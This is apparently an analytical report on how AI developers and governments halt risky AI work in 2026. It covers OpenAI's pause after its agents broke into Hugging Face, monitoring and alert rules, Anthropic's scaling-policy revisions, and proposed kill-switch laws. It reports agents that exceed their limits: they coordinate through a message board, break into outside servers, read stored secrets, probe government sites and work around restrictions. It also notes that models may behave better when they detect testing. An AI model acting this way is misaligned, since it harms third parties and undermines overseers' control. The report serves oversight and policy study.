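Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work fairly quickly and reviewed the rest case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. Agents had first begun to leave each other notes during this stage.

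A second concern involved Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release and that had played no part in the break-in. Astra did so well in hacking tests that on the night of 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, announced a pause in any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

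| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| After 20 July | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| 7 August | Pause in Astra work that does not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own stop rule. Read literally, the instruction to halt further development covers all work on a Critical model, and OpenAI continued the work that met its new requirements. The company could reply that it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that the rule only required it to specify the necessary safeguards, which it was doing as it went along. That reading is reasonable, but it weakens the rule to a requirement to improve security during development, with the company deciding when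 the improvement is enough.

OpenAI does not say in its posts who ordered the two-week pause or who approved the restart on 28 August. On paper, both decisions belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. In its first post on the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, and it later added that it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Neither statement shows that either body decided anything. If the committee ordered the pause, it used a power over training that the Delaware terms do not clearly give it. If the leadership ordered it, the pause shows that executives will sometimes choose a costly delay themselves, but the next pause would depend on their being willing to do so again.

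On 26 August OpenAI promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". It restarted its largest run two days later, which makes the silence more noticeable.

### What OpenAI knew when it restarted

OpenAI had kept the large run on hold while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models would behave. The run was for future versions of Astra, so restarting it and releasing Astra were separate decisions. The published evidence mostly concerns the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulation of the hacking test that included bait systems, which agents could break into instead of solving the task. Astra never tried to break into them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had played a smaller part in the break-in, tried in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards.

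This is a big improvement, but how reassuring it is depends on the number of tests. If none of n independent tests shows a behaviour, its true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/n. It would therefore take some 3,000 clean tests to show that fewer than one agent in 1,000 would try to break in. Even that rate may be too high when many agents work at once. If 1,200 agents each had a one-in-1,000 chance, independently of one another, the probability that at least one would try is

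1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

In July, agents passed what they had learned to others, so a single agent could matter a great deal. A model may also behave better if it notices that it is being tested. OpenAI had strengthened its isolation and monitoring too, so it was not relying on good behaviour alone. Those measures should catch some of what the tests miss.

OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government sites, KQED reported. The company may have restarted too early, or it may have become quicker to stop. Only the second explanation would be good news, but the pause is consistent with both.

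### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's most specific reform concerns the kind of decision that went wrong in June. Software now monitors training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. As OpenAI describes it, simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

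On 27 June the responders had to judge whether real and unusual behaviour was serious enough to justify a stop, and they thought it was not. Under the new rule they would only have had to establish whether the alert was false. Because agents really were using the message board, the responders would have had to pause the test without first agreeing on how dangerous the behaviour was.

This applies only to the most serious alerts. If the system had given the June activity a lower grade, staff would have had the same discretion as before. By letting software grade each alert, OpenAI has reduced the temptation to play down a risk, as bank staff did with bad loans. But the company still decides how sensitive the software is, and after a month of false alarms there will be pressure to make it less sensitive.

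In its description, OpenAI doesn't say whether one team can clear an alert if another disagrees, or what happens to a team that ignores the rule. The research team helps make the decision, although it may want the run to continue. Its involvement is useful because researchers are often the quickest to recognise a software fault. Requiring the safety or security team to agree would keep the researchers' knowledge in the decision without letting them clear an alert alone.

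In its August report, OpenAI said it was still working on a way to end tests automatically when the people on call do not respond quickly. Without this, a test keeps running if nobody answers the alert. The rule makes stopping the default only if the halt needs no human action. OpenAI's stated goal is fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from investigating this incident, so they should do well on it. A fairer test would be an incident that nobody had used to improve them. The events of 19 July give a rough idea of what the time limit could achieve. If staff had been required to pause the test within 30 minutes of that day's alert, they would have done so by about 12:33, some two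 hours before agents read the company's stored secrets. However, the alert came from a separate security tool, and the rule might not have applied to it.

Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and each pause delays the researchers. This burden is modest for a test that can resume in the afternoon. It is greater for a large training run, where a false alarm may hold up thousands of processors and a team may feel pressure to find an innocent explanation before the half-hour is over. The word "conclusively" guards against this, if those who later review the team's decisions take it seriously.

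### The critics' case and OpenAI's answer

Not For Private Gain argues that the break-in was foreseeable and avoidable, and that the nonprofit is too weak to oversee the company. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help with oversight. The members of the Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors, and as of September the nonprofit had no chief executive of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

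Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter is the exception. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are important customers of OpenAI. Under the Delaware terms, directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, but it is hard to check whether they do. The terms also required at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. As of early September, OpenAI had not named one.

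These criticisms are well founded, but they don't explain the failure in June and July. Even the company's incident leaders missed the message board's importance, so a fully staffed committee with no shared directors probably wouldn't have heard about it either. More staff would have helped only if they had seen the alerts directly or if the company had been required to report certain events to them. Independence and staffing matter more for slower decisions, such as when to restart the largest run or whether Astra was ready for release.

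The critics have the stronger case on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated Astra Critical while the 2025 version was still in place. Not For Private Gain complains that the company improvised Astra's safeguards, although the framework was supposed to set them out in advance. OpenAI has a partial defence, since a detailed standard from 2025 would probably have missed some of what it learned in July, and on 18 August it promised to revise the framework. But the main advantage of a stop rule is that people agree to it before they know what they will lose by following it, and a company that writes the rule during the emergency gives up that advantage.

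In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It mainly covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and notes that it omits the duty to stop development at the Critical level. California can fine OpenAI for violating the new document, but not for violating the Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's clearest stop rule. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires.

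*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. The framework relies on detailed assessments of what each model can do, so losing experienced safety staff would weaken it even if every committee stayed in place.

OpenAI deserves credit for the pause. It held back valuable work when, as far as its published account shows, no outside authority had ordered it to. It also published a detailed record of its mistakes, which is more than Biotrial did after the death in Rennes. Axios suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks, although Anthropic had earlier promised to pause under certain conditions. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The break-in had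 already harmed another company, so the two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop on a warning alone. The Astra decision is better evidence because that model had not yet hurt anyone.

OpenAI has kept describing its approach in separate posts. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use and incident response. No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December, and the 2025 version does not contain the 30-minute rule.

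## Anthropic's promise to pause and what replaced it

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, a few months before OpenAI paused training that summer. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met one of the policy's main danger thresholds, the policy no longer required it to halt anything.

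### The rule of 2023

The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the containment levels for dangerous organisms, and each level required its own safeguards against theft and misuse. PC Gamer quotes the clause under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

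Anthropic planned to test a model every three months, and whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The tests were meant to give a warning when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that only just passed one test would then be tested again by the time its effective compute had grown fourfold, before the sixfold growth that would make it dangerous.

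Anthropic's staff ran the tests, and its board approved them in advance. A designated employee, the responsible scaling officer, had to make sure the company followed the policy. Nobody outside Anthropic could declare that a model had crossed a threshold. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

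Anthropic's promise to pause was a better stop rule than most companies have written since. It set the tests in advance, allowed a margin for error and specified the consequence. But Anthropic wrote the rule, could amend it and measured the results.

In May 2025 the rule led Anthropic to apply its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because the company could not rule out that the model needed them. There is no public record of a training pause under the rule.

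The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how the rule developed:

| Version | Date | Changes that bear on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a duty to argue that a model is far from a threshold; tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
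| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires third-level security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the promise to pause regardless of competitors; adds risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may pause in other cases too; revises the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
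| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research again |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to make a case that a model was safe, whereas previously the model only had to stay below a fixed score. NASA's contractors normally faced the same burden of proof before a launch, but Anthropic still judged whether its own case was convincing.

### When Anthropic would still delay

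Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safety standards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". PC Gamer's report that the new version replaced pausing with softer language is broadly right about the central promise, but an appendix still describes two situations in which Anthropic would delay development, and both remain in Version 3.4.

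In one scenario, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay training and release until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic could therefore restart because a rival had narrowed the gap, even if the safety problem was still unsolved.

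In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that its model is safe. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

The policy does not promise a delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Since April 2026, Anthropic has said in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, which leaves it free to stop, as it always was.

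### Who decides under version 3.4

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Staff with the relevant expertise draft it, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve it and make the final decision on any resulting plans for development or release.

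The Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to take over some of the control of Anthropic. As the company described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who would gradually gain the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

| Who | What they learn | Power to stop |
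|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The full report and internal criticism | Decide on development and release |
| Board | The same, after those two have decided | Must approve the report in one special case; can also use its general authority over management |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same, plus regular briefings | Must approve the report in the same special case |
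| Outside reviewers | A private version of the report | None |
| At least 200 employees | The full report | None, but can report violations anonymously |

The special case arises when Anthropic concludes that AI as a whole poses a high risk but that its own models add little to it. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This requirement is the closest the policy comes to giving an independent body the authority to stop, and it applies where self-interest is most likely to distort the reasoning. But management writes the report, so it has the first say on how much the decision relies on that argument. The report can also cover models that employees are already using, so a refusal may come after some of the harm has occurred.

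In all other cases the trust must act through the board, by electing directors who might overrule or replace the chief executive. That could work over months, but it is far too slow for an experiment that is going wrong. Outside reviewers also need the trust's approval, and the trust can request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and recommended that it do so next time.

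Both of the people who make the final decision have a great deal at stake. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, are both co-founders of Anthropic, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the other developers. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

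The argument needs a stronger premise than it first appears to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's model has a 4% chance, independently of each other. The combined risk is

1 − 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 5.9%.

If a pause halves Anthropic's own risk and changes nothing else, the combined risk drops to

1 − 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 5.0%.

Even if the rival keeps going, the pause does more harm than good only if it makes the rival more dangerous. In this example, the rival's risk would have to rise from 4% to about 5%. That could happen if Anthropic's safety research would have protected the rival's users too, or if the rival hired Anthropic's staff and took over its customers. These effects are plausible in a year-long pause but much less likely in a two-week pause like OpenAI's. The policy does not distinguish between long and short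 pauses, although a company that cannot promise a long one could still promise a short one.

Every leading developer can also make the same argument about the others. If Anthropic continues because OpenAI might, OpenAI can continue for the same reason. OpenAI, a competitor in Anthropic's argument, slowed down in August. An AI analyst told Axios at the time that a company that did not pause would most likely reach AGI first (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

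Anthropic argues that the solution has to be collective. It writes in the policy that third parties should ideally govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company called on the major laboratories in June 2026 to slow or temporarily pause frontier research, days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing. Although the timing invites suspicion, the position is consistent, because a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone, as a factory owner might support a pollution tax without volunteering to pay it.

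### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, publicly defended version 3.0. He had always thought of the original as a first attempt that would change a great deal. He thought company promises were mainly meant to build agreement on pausing under certain conditions, which governments could then turn into law. The political will for that had fallen well short of his hopes. Before joining the company, he had written that such promises could contain escape clauses for when a less careful developer was about to pull ahead.

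Critics replied that Anthropic's employees had described the policy differently. One critic recalled hearing from employees more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Others said that people had relied on it when making career decisions. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

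Both sides are partly right about the history. From October 2024, sixteen months before version 3.0, the published policy included a footnote stating that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without adequate ones. But few readers would have considered a footnote central to the policy. In its introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic describes the previous commitment as one made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is how the critics had understood it.

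Karnofsky argues that the old policy gave people inside the company a reason to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have serious consequences for the company. Bank staff similarly had a reason to keep loans out of the riskiest categories. If the consequences are milder, the company should be more willing to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but the admission then achieves less.

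### Changing the rule near the threshold

The deeper objection is that a company has not bound itself if it can rewrite the rule when it becomes burdensome. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the trust is consulted but has no veto. A new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. By contrast, a data monitoring committee and a trial's sponsor must both agree to the charter that contains the trial's stop rule.

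The dates give the objection some support. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its third-level security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced that it was applying that level to Claude Opus 4. It revised the threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, in which Anthropic had to judge whether it had crossed that threshold.

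Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. It argued that few employees were in a position to steal a model, and that theft was not the main route to the harms the third level was designed to prevent. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to capture self-reinforcing progress. That is a sensible reading, and the revision may have made no difference in July, because the company's progress had sped up. But when a company revises its own rule a few days before the rule applies to it, an outsider cannot tell whether the company is correcting the rule or evading it.

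Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed a threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, because otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them when a decision is pending.

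The 2023 promise still had some value. While it lasted, breaking it would have embarrassed Anthropic in front of its staff, customers and the press, and that threat probably helped to get the third-level safeguards built on time. Anthropic accepted that embarrassment once, when it withdrew the promise, and carried on. A promise backed only by reputation works until keeping it would hurt the company more than the damage to its reputation would, and in a race for a very valuable technology, that may happen just when the promise is needed.

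In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework. The company handles legal requirements, such as California's, in separate documents, so the law adds little to it.

### The August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. One of them, which the company called Model 2, was somewhat more capable than its best released model, and it had no plans to release it. Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests could no longer register improvements. The company still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low and kept using the model.

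Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse. It does nothing about the danger that the threshold for automated research is meant to catch, in which internal use of AI speeds up AI development until people can no longer follow or control it.

Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with more acceleration likely to follow. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

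In the public report, Anthropic said that research was accelerating by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean growth of about 76 times, compared with 81 times at a factor of two.

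Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. The company's conclusion was therefore defensible, but the public wording should have been more informative. "Less than two" sounds comfortably below a threshold of two, but 1.97 is very close to it.

If Anthropic had accepted METR's strongest criticism in August, it would have had to pursue some ambitious security and monitoring projects. It would also have had to arrange a full outside review, because it had redacted so much of the report. It would not have had to stop anything unless it also concluded that one of the two situations in the appendix applied.

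### Internet access and the November announcement

Anthropic's clearest halt in 2026 was its suspension of live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which was unrelated to the policy's thresholds. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company reviewed its own tests. Mowshowitz wrote that models in one evaluation had gained unintended access to the open internet some 141,000 times, and had hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic had not noticed until that review. On 9 October the company reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had also taken unintended actions on other real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal but suspended the access anyway.

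A partial stop like this one, which let tests continue without the feature that made them dangerous to outsiders, might have helped OpenAI in June. Anthropic imposed it voluntarily. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it because, like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it has no rule about who may halt a test that is already running. The stop came late, after the models had reached other people's websites.

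Anthropic discussed the threshold for automated research again in the documents it filed for its share sale, and Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under the policy, the responsible scaling officer interprets the threshold.

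Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Investors learned of the decision before readers of the safety policy did, possibly because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

The announcement is good evidence for Karnofsky's view of incentives, because Anthropic chose the more cautious reading when it could have waited for a model that undeniably crossed the threshold. The announcement is also good evidence for his critics, because the company continued its research. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Its plans for this stage include logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had already completed another of these plans in October by building an automated system meant to find ways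 past its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to do this.

It is unclear whether the announcement activates the clauses about delay, which apply to a "highly capable" model that exists or is imminent. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Anthropic has therefore crossed a threshold that none of its released models has crossed. If a future model does qualify, Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, or strong evidence that all of them were careful, and either would be hard to find in late 2026.

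### Reviewers who can publish but not stop

METR's work at Anthropic is probably the most thorough outside review that any AI company has allowed. From 12 August to 29 October, METR received internal measurements, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, according to Brinsa. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. One benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of its tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

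The estimate is so uncertain that it could lie on either side of the threshold of two, so someone has to decide how to treat it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the same findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Four days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it based this on its own forecasts.

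Publication does have some effect. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public version. In November the news agency AP (2026) reported METR's estimate on the day it came out, which informed people who would never read a risk report about the acceleration.

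But the company has controlled much of what reviewers can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. For the assessment of research speed, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers accelerate. McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was measuring, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's word.

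The reviews also arrive late. Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and, around the same time, to outside reviewers, who have 30 days to comment. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report described. If research moved at twice its normal pace, it would make more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. A data monitoring committee, by contrast, gives its advice while the trial is still running.

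METR can therefore say publicly that Anthropic may have crossed a line, but someone else has to act on it. Anthropic's policy doesn't give its reviewers the route to a regulator that a data monitoring committee has. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that Congress subpoena the full report and whatever else the company knows.

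## When a government holds the power to stop

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it the same night. An outside reviewer such as METR could not have forced Anthropic to cut off access.

### The order of June 2026

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company shut down Fable and Mythos for all customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly check everyone's nationality. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., so it happened within about seven hours of the letter's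 arrival.

Commerce relied on its power to control exports for national security. Under export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, which probably explains why the order covered employees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary for developers, Newsday (2026) reported.

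Anthropic's statement is the most detailed public account of the evidence, but it contains little detail. The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence of one. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

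The company had an interest in playing down the danger. The government may have had evidence it could not share, and a narrow jailbreak can be the first sign of a broader one. But Commerce gave no public reason, so outsiders could not check whether the order was justified.

Export law was also poorly suited to the apparent danger. If foreign criminals could use the jailbreak to break into computers, American criminals could too. But export law is about foreigners, so the order singled them out. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government never ordered a general shutdown, although its order resulted in one.

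Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A quick appeal was unlikely to help, because the main export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that federal agencies usually face.

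Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June. On 1 July, Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the company still had not been told why Commerce had imposed them. It was therefore also unclear why Commerce had lifted them. Anthropic may have fixed something, or officials may have changed their minds. Zafar also noted that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. This sequence doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but a written reason would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

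The order stopped the use of finished models but did not halt an experiment. Anthropic could keep training their successors, although its foreign staff could not use the two models in their work. An order restricting customers' access would not have affected the internal test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face a month later.

### What the law allows and what Congress might add

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that the government has "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world" and that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. Several members of Congress have proposed one, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will have to start again.

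| Measure | Does it reach training and internal tests? | Who can order a stop | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June | No | Commerce Department | Within hours | Very limited |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Partly, with an exemption for structured testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident, with no waiting period | To the same Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
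| FRONTIER Act | Yes, in the July version | Secretary of Commerce | By emergency order | Federal courts, by default |
| MONITOR Act | Mainly release | New regulator in the Commerce Department | By withholding approval | Federal courts, by default |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes | Secretary of Commerce | By emergency order; most other powers start after 18 months | Federal courts, by default |
| White House accord | Only if the company chooses | The company | No deadline | None needed |
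| EU AI Act | Mostly not before release | European Commission | No deadline | EU courts |

Companies can generally challenge a federal agency's final decision in court unless Congress provides otherwise. Such a case can take months, so a company that wants to resume an experiment quickly has to persuade a judge to suspend the halt order in the meantime.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), written by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sets out the most detailed procedure for an emergency stop. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any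 of these steps, in proportion to the danger.

An incident can be an unintended action by a model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The definition also includes a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend in a high-stakes setting. These behaviors count even if they cause no harm, so the government could act on a warning sign.

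However, the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults, and the exemption makes sense there, because the government should not step in every time a test succeeds in provoking bad behaviour. But the Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test. A lawyer for the government could argue that the agents had left the test once they were on another company's servers, and OpenAI's lawyer could answer that they were still working on its tasks. The bill's published text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI told Hugging Face what had happened, so its drafters could hardly have had that case in mind. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported the bill's launch ten days later, when the gap mattered much more.

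Information would also reach the government slowly, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. On 20 July, OpenAI confirmed its agents' part in the break-in, so a report would have been due on 4 August. The Secretary could act sooner on information from another source, such as the victim, but the victim would have to know which company was responsible.

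A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued it to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Anthropic's models were offline for less than three weeks in June. An order under this bill could last much longer, because the bill sets no expiry date and does not require the government to renew the order.

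The bill is better at establishing whether a stop has happened. The company must preserve the model and its records and confirm that it has carried out the order, and the government must then verify this itself. This is a useful precaution, given that OpenAI had trouble finding every copy of its model in July.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company covered, with $500 million of annual revenue from AI, the fines could equal a year of that revenue after 25 days. But a company with $50 billion of annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, and might choose to pay about 15% of that rather than obey. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and defying a judge would be far riskier.

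### Three bills that rely on the Commerce Department

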